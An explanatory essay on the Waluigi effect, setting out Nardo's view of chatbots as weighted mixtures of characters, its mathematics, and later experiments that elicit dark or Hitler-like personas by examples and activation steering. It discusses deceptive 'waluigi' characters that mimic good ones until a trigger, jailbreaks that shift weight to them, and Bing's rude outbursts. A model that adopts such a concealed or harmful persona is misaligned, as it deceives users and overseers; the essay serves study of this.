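# The Waluigi effect and the view of chatbot conversations as a superposition of characters

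## Language models as simulators of many characters

The Waluigi effect is a conjectured weakness of chatbots. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) claims that training a language model to show a desirable trait makes it easier to draw out the exact opposite trait. Nardo's explanation starts from the idea that a model continues a conversation as a weighted mix of many possible characters, which each new line of text narrows. In this view, a character who only feigns the desired trait is hard to remove because it writes the same lines as a sincere one. Nardo calls the wanted character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi, after the Nintendo character Luigi and his crooked counterpart, Waluigi.

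Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting it to predict the next token more accurately. A model with only this training is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

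Developers can turn a base model into a chatbot in two simple steps, which *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes. They write a program that alternates the model's text with the user's, and they add an opening passage, hidden from the user, that sets the scene and describes the assistant's part. Companies then add post-training, further training that makes the assistant's behaviour more reliable. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score replies, a second model learns to predict the scores, and developers tune the language model to write replies with high predicted scores.

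Each model also has a context window, the amount of preceding text it can take into account. In a plain chat system, only the text in that window carries over from one turn to the next. Two conversations with the same wording up to some point therefore leave the model in the same state at that point, with no separate record of anything it "decided" earlier.

### Simulator and simulacra

In September 2022, a pseudonymous author, janus, published "Simulators", an essay on the online forum LessWrong about what sort of thing a model like GPT-3 is. Writers on AI risk had categories such as agents that pursue an objective, oracles that answer questions truthfully, and genies that carry out commands. Several of the categories came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Janus argued that a base model is none of these, though with the right prompt it can produce text that looks as if any of them wrote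 it.

The argument against calling a language model an "agent" is that training scores only its predictions of the next token, not the consequences of what it writes. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for steering events, or even for steering a text towards passages that are easier to predict. The same model will continue both a zealot's speech and the rebuttal by the zealot's enemy. "Oracle" doesn't fit because training rewards the model for matching the text, even when the text is wrong. "Genie" doesn't fit either, because following instructions is only one of many patterns in human writing, and a base model given a question may well continue with more questions.

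Janus instead distinguished the simulator, which is the model viewed as a rule that continues any text plausibly, from the simulacra, which are the characters and processes that appear in the text. The simulator is comparable to the laws of physics. A failed exam is evidence about the student, even though the laws of physics governed the movement of the pen. Similarly, a foolish answer from a chatbot is evidence about the character that the prompt set up, but only weak evidence about what the model could produce under another prompt. Goals and beliefs belong to the characters. Under what Janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to the model's own limit.

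The simulator description makes no claim about the machinery inside the network. Janus defined simulators by their training objective, whatever their architecture, and applied the description only if the network had really learned to predict. A critic in the comments still thought the core thesis was wrong and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a web page that lists the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The page's writer could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor the product, which is much harder. The critic added that many of the essay's sentences make sense only for a simulation that steps forward through time, not for every system trained to predict. Another commenter replied that, in the intended reading, the text is the state of the simulation and the model supplies the rule that takes it from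 one state to the next. The commenter distinguished this from the mistaken reading that the model holds a representation of the physical Earth and runs it forward. Yudkowsky's example is a good reason not to equate predicting a text with re-running the process that wrote it, but it doesn't count against the intended reading.

### Nardo's weights

Nardo took over this picture and put numbers into it, at least in principle. Let X stand for any process that could have generated the text: a novelist, a forum thread, a chess match between Magnus Carlsen and Queen Elizabeth II. Then

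P(next word | text so far) ∝ Σ over X of P(X) × P(text so far | X) × P(next word | text so far, X)

P(X) is the share of process X in the model before any prompt arrives, and it depends on the training data, the network and the training method. The second factor is how likely X was to write the existing text. Nardo calls the product of these two the "amplitude" of X. Dividing it by the total over all processes gives the weight of X. The third factor is how likely X is to write a given continuation. Weighting the processes this way follows Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given evidence, and Nardo claims only that models follow it roughly.

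Nardo illustrates this with a prompt that describes Alice as smart and then has someone ask her a question. The text might be a factual account of a clever person, or it might be a bad film script in which characters described as brilliant make stupid mistakes whenever the plot requires them. The figures below are invented.

| | Factual account | Bad film script |
|---|---|---|
| Share before the prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 |
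| Probability of the line "Alice is smart" | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Product of the two | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Weight after the prompt | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability that she answers correctly | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The model should give a correct answer with probability 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 87%. If the answer is correct, the script's weight falls from 25% to about 17%. If it is wrong, the weight rises to about 77%. Suppose the description instead claims an IQ of 9000, and that a factual writer would produce such a line with probability 0.0001 and a hack screenwriter with probability 0.009. The script then holds 91% of the weight, and the chance of a correct answer falls to 63%. Extravagant praise therefore makes the answer less likely to be correct, as Nardo predicted. Adding "this story is completely true" does not fix the prompt, because liars and novelists also write that sentence.

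Janus had already described simulations as not fully determined by the text that starts them. Nardo added explicit weights for the characters and a rule for changing those weights, which together predict which characters survive. A character loses weight only when the text contains something it was unlikely to write, so whoever writes a prompt has to exclude unwanted characters by finding words that none of them would have written. If an unwanted character would have been just as likely as the wanted one to write every line so far, its weight relative to the wanted one does not fall, and the waluigi argument depends on this.

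Nardo's formula averages the characters' probabilities, but the post also describes the model as interpolating between their "logits", the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The two operations give different results. Suppose two characters have equal weight, and one would make a certain remark half the time while the other would make it once in ten thousand times. Averaging their probabilities gives 25%, but averaging their logits gives about 1%, because the second character's very low logit pulls the average down sharply. Nardo's later reasoning that whatever is likely for one character is somewhat likely for the chatbot depends on averaging probabilities.

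### Twenty questions

Nardo calls the mixture a "superposition". The term comes from quantum physics, but Shanahan and colleagues use it to mean a probability distribution over characters, which they explain with the game of 20 questions. A person playing this game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object may not have settled on one, since it can make up each answer as it goes, consistent with the earlier ones. Each answer shrinks the set of objects that still fit. To check for this, they propose playing the game, asking for the object, and then having the system generate that last reply again. If it sometimes names a different object that also fits all the answers, it had not settled on a single object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues did not report any trials of this check, and they declined to say whether the characters exist in any form inside the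 network.

Others have since run versions of the game. Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a ten-question version for the classroom and reports one session with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second question was whether the object was relatively small. When the answer was sampled sixteen times from the same history, it was yes fourteen times and no twice. The original game ended at a lamp, and the branch that followed a "no" ended at a car. The demonstration is vivid, but it is weak evidence, since an answerer who already had a lamp in mind might also waver over whether lamps are small.

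Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, came much closer to the original proposal. Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov then asked which option they had chosen and measured the probability of each of the ten possible replies, rather than sampling one reply at a time. The probability was spread across the ten. Every run had the same transcript, and therefore the same model state, up to the question, so the differences between replies could not have come from choices made earlier. The models answered consistently once the text contained the secret option. When the prompt named it, about 99.9% of the probability went to that option. When Shkolnikov let the model draw an option at random and wrote the result into the history, its later answers favoured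 that option in about 99% of branches.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) interrupted a guessing game at several points to ask the model for its secret, and interpreted the changing replies as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov's experiment also offers a different reading of this result. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no secret had been chosen and essentially none when the prompt supplied one, so on that evidence the model in the earlier study had no belief that could drift.

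Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested four models, with and without private notes, as hosts of Hangman and as patients with a secret illness. After four turns they split the conversation, asking for the secret in one branch and proposing rival candidates in the others. A run passed if the model confirmed its own secret and rejected the rest. When the models saw only the public conversation, they passed between 2% and 26% of the time. When their private reasoning was kept from turn to turn, they passed 82% to 98% of Hangman games, though one model passed only 16% of the time as a patient. Baldelli and colleagues also prove that failure is unavoidable for a system that sees only the public text, provided the secret can vary from game to game. If two words still fit the board, the correct reply to some guess depends on which word is the secret, but the system's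 probabilities for its reply are the same either way. A model that always picked the same word could pass. For the mixture view, private notes are more text, and a secret written there has collapsed the mixture even though the user cannot see it.

These results support the analogy's claim that an unwritten choice need not exist. There is less support for its claim that the model holds a set of candidates that shrinks in an orderly way. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a number from one to ten, then asked in separate runs whether it was each of the ten. If a player has a fixed number, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1. For eleven of the models they added up to less than 0.05, because the models said no to nearly every guess. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that no hidden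 number exists. But the result also counts against a tidy mixture over the ten numbers. The probabilities for such a mixture would also add up to 1, since a number with 30% of the weight should get a "yes" 30% of the time.

The answers also don't always stay consistent. In a longer yes-or-no game of comparisons (is it heavier than a cat, longer than a door), only 13.5% of GPT-4o's trials reached 250 questions without a contradiction. Telling it the object at every step raised this only to 21%, so many of the contradictions came from bad comparisons rather than the lack of a settled object. The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

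None of these experiments tests whether the findings about objects also hold for characters. They also used post-trained chat models, whereas Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and thought it unclear how far it still applies after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's later "persona selection model" addresses that question.

### Dividing the mixture

A deeper problem is that the formula does not determine what counts as a character. In the Alice example, one can describe the model as a mix of a factual writer and a hack screenwriter, weighted three to one. One can also describe it as a single process with all the weight, "an author who turns out to be factual three times in four", or as a mix of many processes, one for each complete text that could follow, each certain to write its own text. All three descriptions give the same probability for every next word.

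Nardo acknowledged this problem in a reply under the post, writing that the non-uniqueness makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". Nardo compared it to the preferred basis problem in quantum mechanics, where one physical state splits into components in many ways and something further has to single out one of those ways. Nardo promised a chapter comparing possible solutions.

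Another commenter proposed dropping the physics terms and calling the chat transcript a story and the model a story generator, since the transcript is the only state there is. Stories contain reversals, and a character who loudly hates something is a good candidate for a change of heart, as in *Green Eggs and Ham*. This explains a good deal of what Nardo wanted to explain, but it provides no way to calculate how much a given line should change one's expectations. The formula does, once somebody has specified the characters. A reply defended "superposition" on other grounds, arguing that whoever can add text to a story can change what the earlier parts meant, and that it is hard to write an opening that prevents this.

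Some of the framing's predictions don't depend on how one divides the mixture into characters, because they concern only what the model will write. Replies should vary where the text leaves a matter open and become consistent once the text decides it, as they did in Shkolnikov's experiment. Absurd praise should make answers worse. If someone describes two characters precisely enough to say how likely each is to write a given line, that line should multiply the ratio of their weights by the ratio of those likelihoods, however the rest of the mixture is divided. The characters' starting weights do depend on the division, and so do the number of pretenders and their share of the mixture. Anyone who claims that pretenders hold most of the weight must therefore give a rule for telling one character from another before the claim can be tested.

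## Why the opposite character is hard to rule out, and whether it must win

Nardo's main example in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* is a chatbot meant to dislike croissants. The prompt is a short dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice tells Bob he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees and mocks France. She then tells him he loves bacon and eggs, and he agrees again, calling a full English the only breakfast for a patriot. The user's question becomes Alice's next line, and the model writes Bob's reply.

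The Bob in this dialogue could hate croissants, or he could love them and have some reason to hide it. Either Bob would have spoken these lines, so under the mixture formula they barely change the two characters' relative weights. The second Bob's weight therefore depends on how often such characters appear in texts of this sort, and Nardo gives three reasons to expect them.

### Three reasons to expect a second Bob

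Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. A reader who opened a novel at this dialogue would wonder why Bob has to be told what he hates. Nardo guesses that the story is set in a breakfast dictatorship, where Bob is lying to the breakfast police and will start an uprising by the end of the book. Bob could also be a sincere croissant-hater in a romantic comedy or an advertisement, so the model should allow for both possibilities. Outside fiction too, if a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, its members have probably been discussing them.

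This is a good reason to think that a rule raises the chance of a violation, but the violation may still be unlikely. Suppose pink elephants come up in one thread in 100,000 on an ordinary forum and in one thread in 100 on a forum that bans them. They would be a thousand times more common on the second forum, but 99% of its threads would still not mention them.

Nardo's next reason is that specifying a luigi, by prompting or by training, supplies most of the information needed to specify its opposite. Nardo treats a character as a list of traits, each with a sign and a strength. ChatGPT might be polite (+0.8), politically liberal (+0.4), racist (−0.7), smart (+0.3) and deceitful (−0.2). Nearly all the information is in the traits, because "polite" is a complicated idea and a plus or minus sign is a single bit. Nardo first measures this information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the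 shortest program that produces a given description. A note then replaces it with a measure based on the model's starting probabilities, −log₂ P(X), on which each extra bit halves a character's share.

On that measure, even a simple reversal lowers a character's starting weight. If the opposite character takes five more bits to describe than the luigi, it starts with 1/32 of the luigi's weight. Reversing only Bob's attitude to croissants gives a Bob who openly says he loves them, and the dialogue has already ruled him out. A Bob who hides his love of croissants must also be willing to lie and have a motive for lying, which takes more bits to describe. It also isn't obvious which traits to reverse. The opposite of a patient teacher could be an impatient teacher or a patient saboteur.

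The remaining reason is that stories pair protagonists with antagonists, and a reader can often guess the antagonist by inverting the protagonist. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind, love dogs and want a family, while Cruella De Vil is cruel, hates dogs and wants fur. A model trained on a vast number of stories should be able to predict antagonists in the same way. But Cruella is a separate person from Roger, so this pattern only gives a model grounds to predict that a croissant-lover will enter the scene. It needs training on stories about secret traitors to predict that Bob himself is the croissant-lover.

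Nardo treats the three reasons as one explanation in three forms, but only the point about rules applies directly to a Bob who is pretending. The other two explain why it is easy for a model to produce an opposite character once something in the text prompts it to.

### The collapse argument

Nardo then makes a stronger claim, labelled a tentative conjecture, that waluigis are "attractor states", conditions that a conversation falls into and does not leave. The argument has four steps.

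1. Bob starts as a mixture of luigi and waluigi.
2. Some lines are likely from waluigi and very unlikely from luigi, such as a declaration of love for croissants. Since waluigi is part of the mixture, every reply has some chance of containing such a line.
3. If the line appears, luigi's weight drops to almost nothing and stays there.
4. No line does the same to waluigi. He is imitating luigi, so anything that luigi is likely to say, waluigi is likely to say too.

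Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation will end in a waluigi, and that a single line can cause this.

Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as evidence. In early 2023, users published transcripts in which it turned rude or rebellious, including one that began with a question about when *Avatar* was showing. Nardo writes that the chatbot never switched back to being polite in these examples. His explanation is that rude people are sometimes polite, but polite people are never rude. A rude reply therefore rules out the polite character, while a polite reply leaves both possible.

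The transcripts are weak evidence for this. Nardo took them from a list of Bing's misbehaviour, and users whose chatbot was briefly rude and then apologised had less reason to publish the exchange. A quarrel also tends to continue, whether or not a hostile character was present from the start. One commenter reported that ChatGPT went back to its usual manner after a single bad reply, but had not tested this rigorously. Someone asked in reply why the well-behaved character should count as a luigi rather than a waluigi that had gone back into hiding. But if a return to good behaviour can always count as renewed pretence, no transcript could show a waluigi turning back, so the lack of such transcripts is not evidence of anything.

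### Luigi says A

The weak point in the argument is the move from "some chance at every reply" to "certain in the end". A commenter under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* objected that each harmless line makes it a little less likely that a waluigi will ever appear. Vivek Hebbar then gave an example in which Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal chance, and each starts with a weight of one half.

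Luigi writes a run of n A's with probability 1, and waluigi writes it with probability 1/2^n. After n A's, waluigi's weight is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2^n) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2^n) = 1/(2^n + 1)

and the chance that the next output is a B is half of that.

| A's so far | Waluigi's weight | Chance that the next output is B | Chance of a B within that many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
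| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 43.8% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 49.95% |

The chance of a B never reaches zero, but it shrinks so fast that the chance of ever seeing one is only one half. To see why, suppose a coin toss at the start chooses luigi or waluigi, and the chosen character writes everything. This produces the same texts, with the same probabilities, as drawing each output from the mixture. Half the time the coin picks luigi, who never says B.

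The same reasoning applies to other mixtures. If a model updates the weights in its mixture exactly, takes the whole text into account and writes the text by sampling from that mixture, the chance that it eventually collapses into a waluigi cannot exceed the waluigi's starting weight. This is because the weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. In Hebbar's example, the first output lowers the waluigi's weight from 1/2 to 1/3 with probability 3/4 or raises it to 1 with probability 1/4, so the expected weight is still 1/2. Nardo noted this property for the case of unlimited memory in a follow-up post later the same month, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*.

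Nardo was right that the evidence is asymmetric. Each A is one bit of evidence for luigi, who was twice as likely to say it, while a single B is conclusive evidence for waluigi. Nardo connects this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average output provides for its real writer over a rival. The divergence is one bit per output if luigi is the writer, but infinite if waluigi is, because half of waluigi's outputs would be impossible for luigi. But luigi's frequent small gains in weight and waluigi's rare large ones cancel out on average, so the asymmetry explains why a collapse into waluigi would be sudden without making one more probable.

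Nardo accepted that the critics might be right about the maths, but doubted that a waluigi who says B half the time would survive training. Nardo suggested that the remaining waluigis would be deceptive from the start, each with its own phrase that triggers the change. A perfect mimic of this kind provides no evidence until it turns, so its weight doesn't change before then. That removes the decline in the table but not the cap. If a mimic starts with 10% of the weight and would turn at the 500th reply, the chance of a collapse is zero for the first 499 replies and 10% at the 500th.

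The remaining dispute is about starting weights. Another commenter questioned whether the mixture should include any character who behaves like luigi forever. If it includes none, every possible Bob would eventually turn, so the waluigis start with all the weight and collapse is certain without breaking the cap. Nardo's three reasons suggest that waluigis have some weight, but they don't establish how much, which depends on how one divides the mixture into characters.

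### A limited memory

The cap also assumes that the model can use the whole conversation. Tom Shlomi pointed out in the comments that a real model can use only what fits in its context window. Suppose the window in Hebbar's example holds ten outputs, and waluigi keeps saying B once he has said it. However long the run of A's, the model can use only the last ten. Waluigi's weight therefore never falls below 1/1025, so the chance of a B at each step never falls below 1/2050, and a B is certain to appear eventually.

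Abram Demski defended the conjecture on the same grounds. A model with a fixed window is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state, which here is the text in the window. Evidence for luigi keeps dropping out of the window, so it cannot accumulate without limit. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes models as Markov chains with a large but finite number of states.

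The switch can take a very long time, however. In the ten-output example, about half of all conversations switch within the first ten outputs, and the rest take another 2,050 outputs on average. That average rises to about 2.1 million with a window of 20. With a window of 50 it is about 2.3 × 10^15, or some 71 million years at one output a second, so the certainty of an eventual switch has no bearing on any actual conversation.

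A waluigi who says B less often can reveal himself sooner. Suppose the window holds 1,000 outputs. Once it is full of A's, a waluigi who says B half the time would need more than 10^300 outputs to reveal himself. If he says B only once in a thousand outputs, a full window of A's reduces his weight from 50% to 27%, and the average wait is about 3,700 outputs. The window therefore matters most for characters who slip about once per window.

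The switch to waluigi is permanent only if he never says A again. If he kept choosing at random, he would eventually say A ten times in a row. The last B would then drop out of the window, and luigi would return with a weight of 1024/1025. The model would alternate between the two forever, spending about half its time on each. Nardo's own toy model, in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, includes the assumption explicitly. Its waluigi stays unfriendly as long as the window contains an unfriendly word, and in the long run the text contains only unfriendly words.

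In a comment on Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Tomek Korbak objected that language models give every token a nonzero probability, so no state is strictly absorbing and a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo answered that absorbing states would be strictly absorbing at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. In Hebbar's example, that setting would also prevent the switch to waluigi. A is the more probable output at the start, at 75%, and each A makes another A more probable, so the chatbot would never say B.

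Other readers doubted that forgetting matters much. Neel Nanda expected users to stay within GPT-4's context window, which then held up to 32,768 tokens, and expected nearly all the interesting behaviour to occur there. Nardo replied that people would find ways to fill a window of any size. The commenter Robert_AIZI pointed out that a chat system can keep its opening instructions when it discards older text. If those instructions contain something that guarantees a luigi, the luigi will persist however long the conversation runs.

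Shlomi argued more broadly that, even without a full context window, most imperfections in a model should favour waluigi, because many small updates are harder to track than one large one. This is plausible. Roger Dearnaley noted that models recall the middle of a long context less well than its beginning and end, which could weaken the evidence from a long run of good behaviour. How closely real models follow the updating rule would have to be measured.

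With exact updating and unlimited memory, switches in an example like Hebbar's should become rarer as the well-behaved replies accumulate, but with a short context window, the rate should fall and then level off. One commenter thought that waluigis appeared sooner than the window could explain. Another had never seen it happen and suspected that people had picked out the quick cases.

Nardo later weakened the original claim. In the comments under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo wrote that the switch is not inevitable and that "attractor" may be the wrong technical word. Nardo meant that luigi's weight grows slowly and can be reversed, while waluigi's can jump to 100% with one token and stay there. Waluigis are only approximately absorbing, and a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word endlessly. The follow-up adds that waluigis are not the most likely of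 these traps. Under its definition, a set of states is absorbing if the model is unlikely ever to leave it. A window filled with 50 A's is therefore also close to absorbing, and it preserves luigi.

### Good characters who pretend to be bad

The third step of the collapse argument assumes that a luigi would never say the incriminating line. One commenter objected that good characters often pretend to be bad, like the gruff man with a heart of gold. Nardo agreed that the mixture would contain double and triple agents, but guessed that their weight was small. He added that a double agent is still deceptive and will produce the content that the developers wanted to prevent. This is a fair point about safety, since harmful instructions are harmful whatever the character's motives. But in accepting that a good character could say the line, Nardo also concedes that the line does not permanently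 rule out the luigi.

The change is reversible if luigi has even a small chance of saying such a line. Suppose that luigi says B once in a thousand outputs, as a ruse or a slip, and that waluigi still says A half the time. A single B multiplies the odds in waluigi's favour by 500, and nine A's in a row bring them back to about where they were.

A related problem is that the four steps apply whether or not the traits are good. If the prompt describes a Bob who loves croissants, the pretender secretly hates them, and by the same argument he should win. Several commenters suggested exploiting this by setting up a villain and waiting for the hidden hero to appear. If bad characters have an advantage, it must come from the training texts, which would have to contain more secret villains than secret heroes. One commenter thought that stories do lean that way, but they also include many misers and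 criminals who reform.

The assumption of perfect mimicry is also weaker for characters drawn from stories because, as another commenter observed, an author who plans a twist usually leaves subtle clues. If the waluigis in a model's mixture come from such stories, a long stretch without clues is evidence against them, so their weight should fall.

### Text that the model did not write

The cap applies only to text that the model samples from its own mixture. It still holds when a user adds lines that are equally likely whichever Bob is answering. But a user can write a line that belongs mainly in stories about secret rebels. If waluigi starts with 1% of the weight and the line is 1,000 times more likely in his kind of story than in luigi's, his weight rises to 91% after that one line.

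Nardo argues that many jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developers' rules, work by shifting weight to a badly behaved character already in the mixture, rather than by tricking a well-behaved one into behaving badly. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result. If a model is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a sufficiently distinct ill-behaved part, some prompt will make it behave like the ill-behaved part, however small that part's starting weight.

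## What happens to the character during a conversation

If the collapse argument is right, a real model should shift weight from some characters to others as text accumulates, the shift should be sudden, and a turn for the worse should be harder to reverse than a turn for the better. These three claims can be checked separately, but the early Sydney transcripts are too selective a sample to settle any of them.

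### Bringing out a persona by example

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples it takes to bring out a persona that a chat model rarely adopts. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They used five questionnaires, which covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 statements, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. The persona's answer is yes for half of the statements and no for the rest, so a model can't match it just by agreeing with everything.

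The researchers filled the conversation with up to 128 questions, writing the persona's answer where the model's reply would go. They then asked a new question and recorded the probability of the persona's answer. As they added examples, this probability rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off near 100%.

They also pushed on the network directly. They compared its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) on answers that fit the persona and answers that don't, and added a multiple of the difference at one layer. Researchers call this activation steering. One equation describes the combined effect of examples and steering:

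log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the persona's probability divided by the probability of its absence, so zero means an even chance. The term b is the log-odds before any example or push, and it is negative for a persona that the model seldom adopts. The push has strength m, and each unit of strength adds a to the log-odds. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α sets how quickly the effect of further examples shrinks. If α is zero, every example adds the same amount, as Bayes' rule requires when examples are independent and equally informative. If α is between zero and one, the total keeps growing, but by less with each example.

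The table uses invented values: b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with a push that adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Probability of the persona, no push | Probability with the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |
| 128 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The push lowers the crossover point, where the persona becomes more likely than not, from 36 examples to 16.

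Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation's four constants separately for each questionnaire. To test the equation, they fitted it without some of the push strengths, then predicted the results at those strengths. The predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results, as did Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples.

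This strongly supports the idea that models accumulate evidence about how the speaker will behave, on roughly the scale that Nardo's formula implies. It is weaker support for using the equation to forecast, because the held-out cases tested new push strengths on the same personas, and most of those strengths lay between ones already used in the fit. The equation can't predict how easily a sixth persona would appear without measurements of that persona.

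The shift is also sudden only in a limited sense. In the invented example, the probability takes 48 examples to rise from 12% to 88%. Real conversations might shift more sharply, since the researchers fitted averages over 100 random sequences of examples, and an average can look smooth even if each sequence flips abruptly at a different point. But no questionnaire answer is as decisive as the single line in Nardo's conjecture, which a luigi would almost never write. The experiment also had only two hypotheses, the persona and its absence, and every example pointed towards the persona, so it leaves open what happens when a character conceals itself or when later lines contradict earlier ones.

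### How far the updating departs from Bayes' rule

The fitted α means that a hundred examples count for less than a hundred times as much as one. This could be a flaw in the model's updating, or it could be sensible because the statements in a questionnaire overlap. Someone who has admitted to enjoying manipulation has already partly answered the next question about using people, so an exact Bayesian would also give the later answer less weight.

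If it is a flaw, it matters for the cap on waluigis, which assumes exact updating. If n A's in Hebbar's example of A's and B's counted only as much as √n of them should, the chance of ever seeing a B would rise from 50% to about 86%. A B would still not be certain, because the evidence for luigi would grow without limit. Shlomi's suspicion that imperfect updating favours the waluigi is right in this case, even with unlimited memory.

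Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the departure more directly in base models. In one test, about a speaker's favourite author, they recorded the odds that a model gave to Shakespeare over Jane Austen, then added a remark that the speaker prefers "social observers" and recorded the odds again. Separately, they measured the probability that the model gave to that remark if the speaker was an admirer of each author. Bayes' rule then gives how much the odds should have changed. The test checks a model against its own probabilities, so a model can pass with little knowledge of literature.

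Across 6,460 such comparisons, larger models agreed more closely with the rule, with a correlation of 0.906 between agreement and the logarithm of model size. But every model moved its odds too little. The largest, a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters, moved them by just under half the required amount on average, and in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is related to how improbable their evidence sentences were. They tested no chat models and no models larger than the Qwen one, so the trend is encouraging for Nardo's formula but doesn't establish how well it fits current systems.

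Updating may get worse over long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same measure to games in which a model has to work out, for instance, what type of opponent it faces, a problem that resembles identifying a character from its lines. Agreement with Bayes' rule declined as the game went on.

### From a few facts to a whole person

A yes-or-no questionnaire covers a narrow set of traits, but in Nardo's view a model that takes on some of a character's traits should take on its others too. In 2026, another group of researchers tested this with harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birth in Austria near the German border. They put the facts into the prompt as questions with first-person answers, without training the model further. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler roughly half the time, and after 15 it almost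 always did.

Llama's answers to unrelated questions changed as well. A second model scored them from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted a well-behaved assistant, and with 32 facts the score fell to between 20 and 30. GPT-4.1 took on the identity nearly as often, but its score fell only to between 70 and 80. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. On a broader set of 38, Llama's score fell from about 91 to about 74. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona. This fits the idea that the model needs a coherent, familiar character to select, not just a shared topic.

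However, the change may be shallower than it looks. When another reader tried similar prompts, Llama's replies sometimes included a remark that the user seemed to be assembling somebody's profile. The researchers had seen the same thing and agreed that personas installed by example are largely role-play. Much of the weight in the mixture may therefore have gone to an assistant playing Hitler rather than to Hitler himself. The replies can be just as harmful, but unlike a waluigi, such an assistant has a reason to stop when the game ends.

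### Whether bad turns last longer

A fair comparison would install a good character and a bad one with equally strong evidence, then count how many contrary lines it takes to undo each. No published study appears to have done this. The Hitler experiments came close to doing it for the bad character. The researchers first trained GPT-4.1 on the facts, then filled its prompt with answers from an ordinary AI, such as that it has no body and so wears no glasses. These answers recovered 68% of the lost score for good behaviour when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. The researchers did not test whether bad examples could dislodge an equally well-trained good character.

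Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in *Old Habits Die Hard*, but for kinds of reply rather than characters. They asked three open models series of similar questions and recorded how often one kind of reply followed another. The table gives their averages, arranged by whether the reply was desirable.

| Test | Good reply followed by another good one | Bad reply followed by another bad one |
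|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 90% | 67% |
| Refusing harmful requests (Do-Not-Answer) | 89% | 70% |
| Not deferring to a user's wrong answer | 89% | 25% |
| Factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 68% | 44% |
| Factual accuracy (Natural Questions) | 38% | 74% |

Models often returned to good replies after a bad one. A model that had just complied with a harmful request refused the next one about a third of the time. Bad replies were more likely to persist than good ones only on Natural Questions, where the models were usually wrong anyway.

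The table can't distinguish a bad state that is hard to escape from a bad reply that is simply common, because in a process with only two states, the rates of leaving them determine how often each occurs in the long run. A model that leaves refusal 10% of the time and compliance 33% of the time will end up refusing about 77% of requests. The table is still evidence against a strong version of the waluigi claim, in which a model almost never recovers from one bad reply. Simhi and colleagues did find that history had some influence, since replies tended to repeat even when they held the question fixed and varied only what came before. Most of this effect disappeared when they shuffled unrelated topics together.

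### Drifting from the Assistant and returning

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside the network for the character it is currently playing. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the replies for each role. They then subtracted the average activations for role-playing replies from the average for ordinary Assistant replies. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. The position of a new reply along this direction indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

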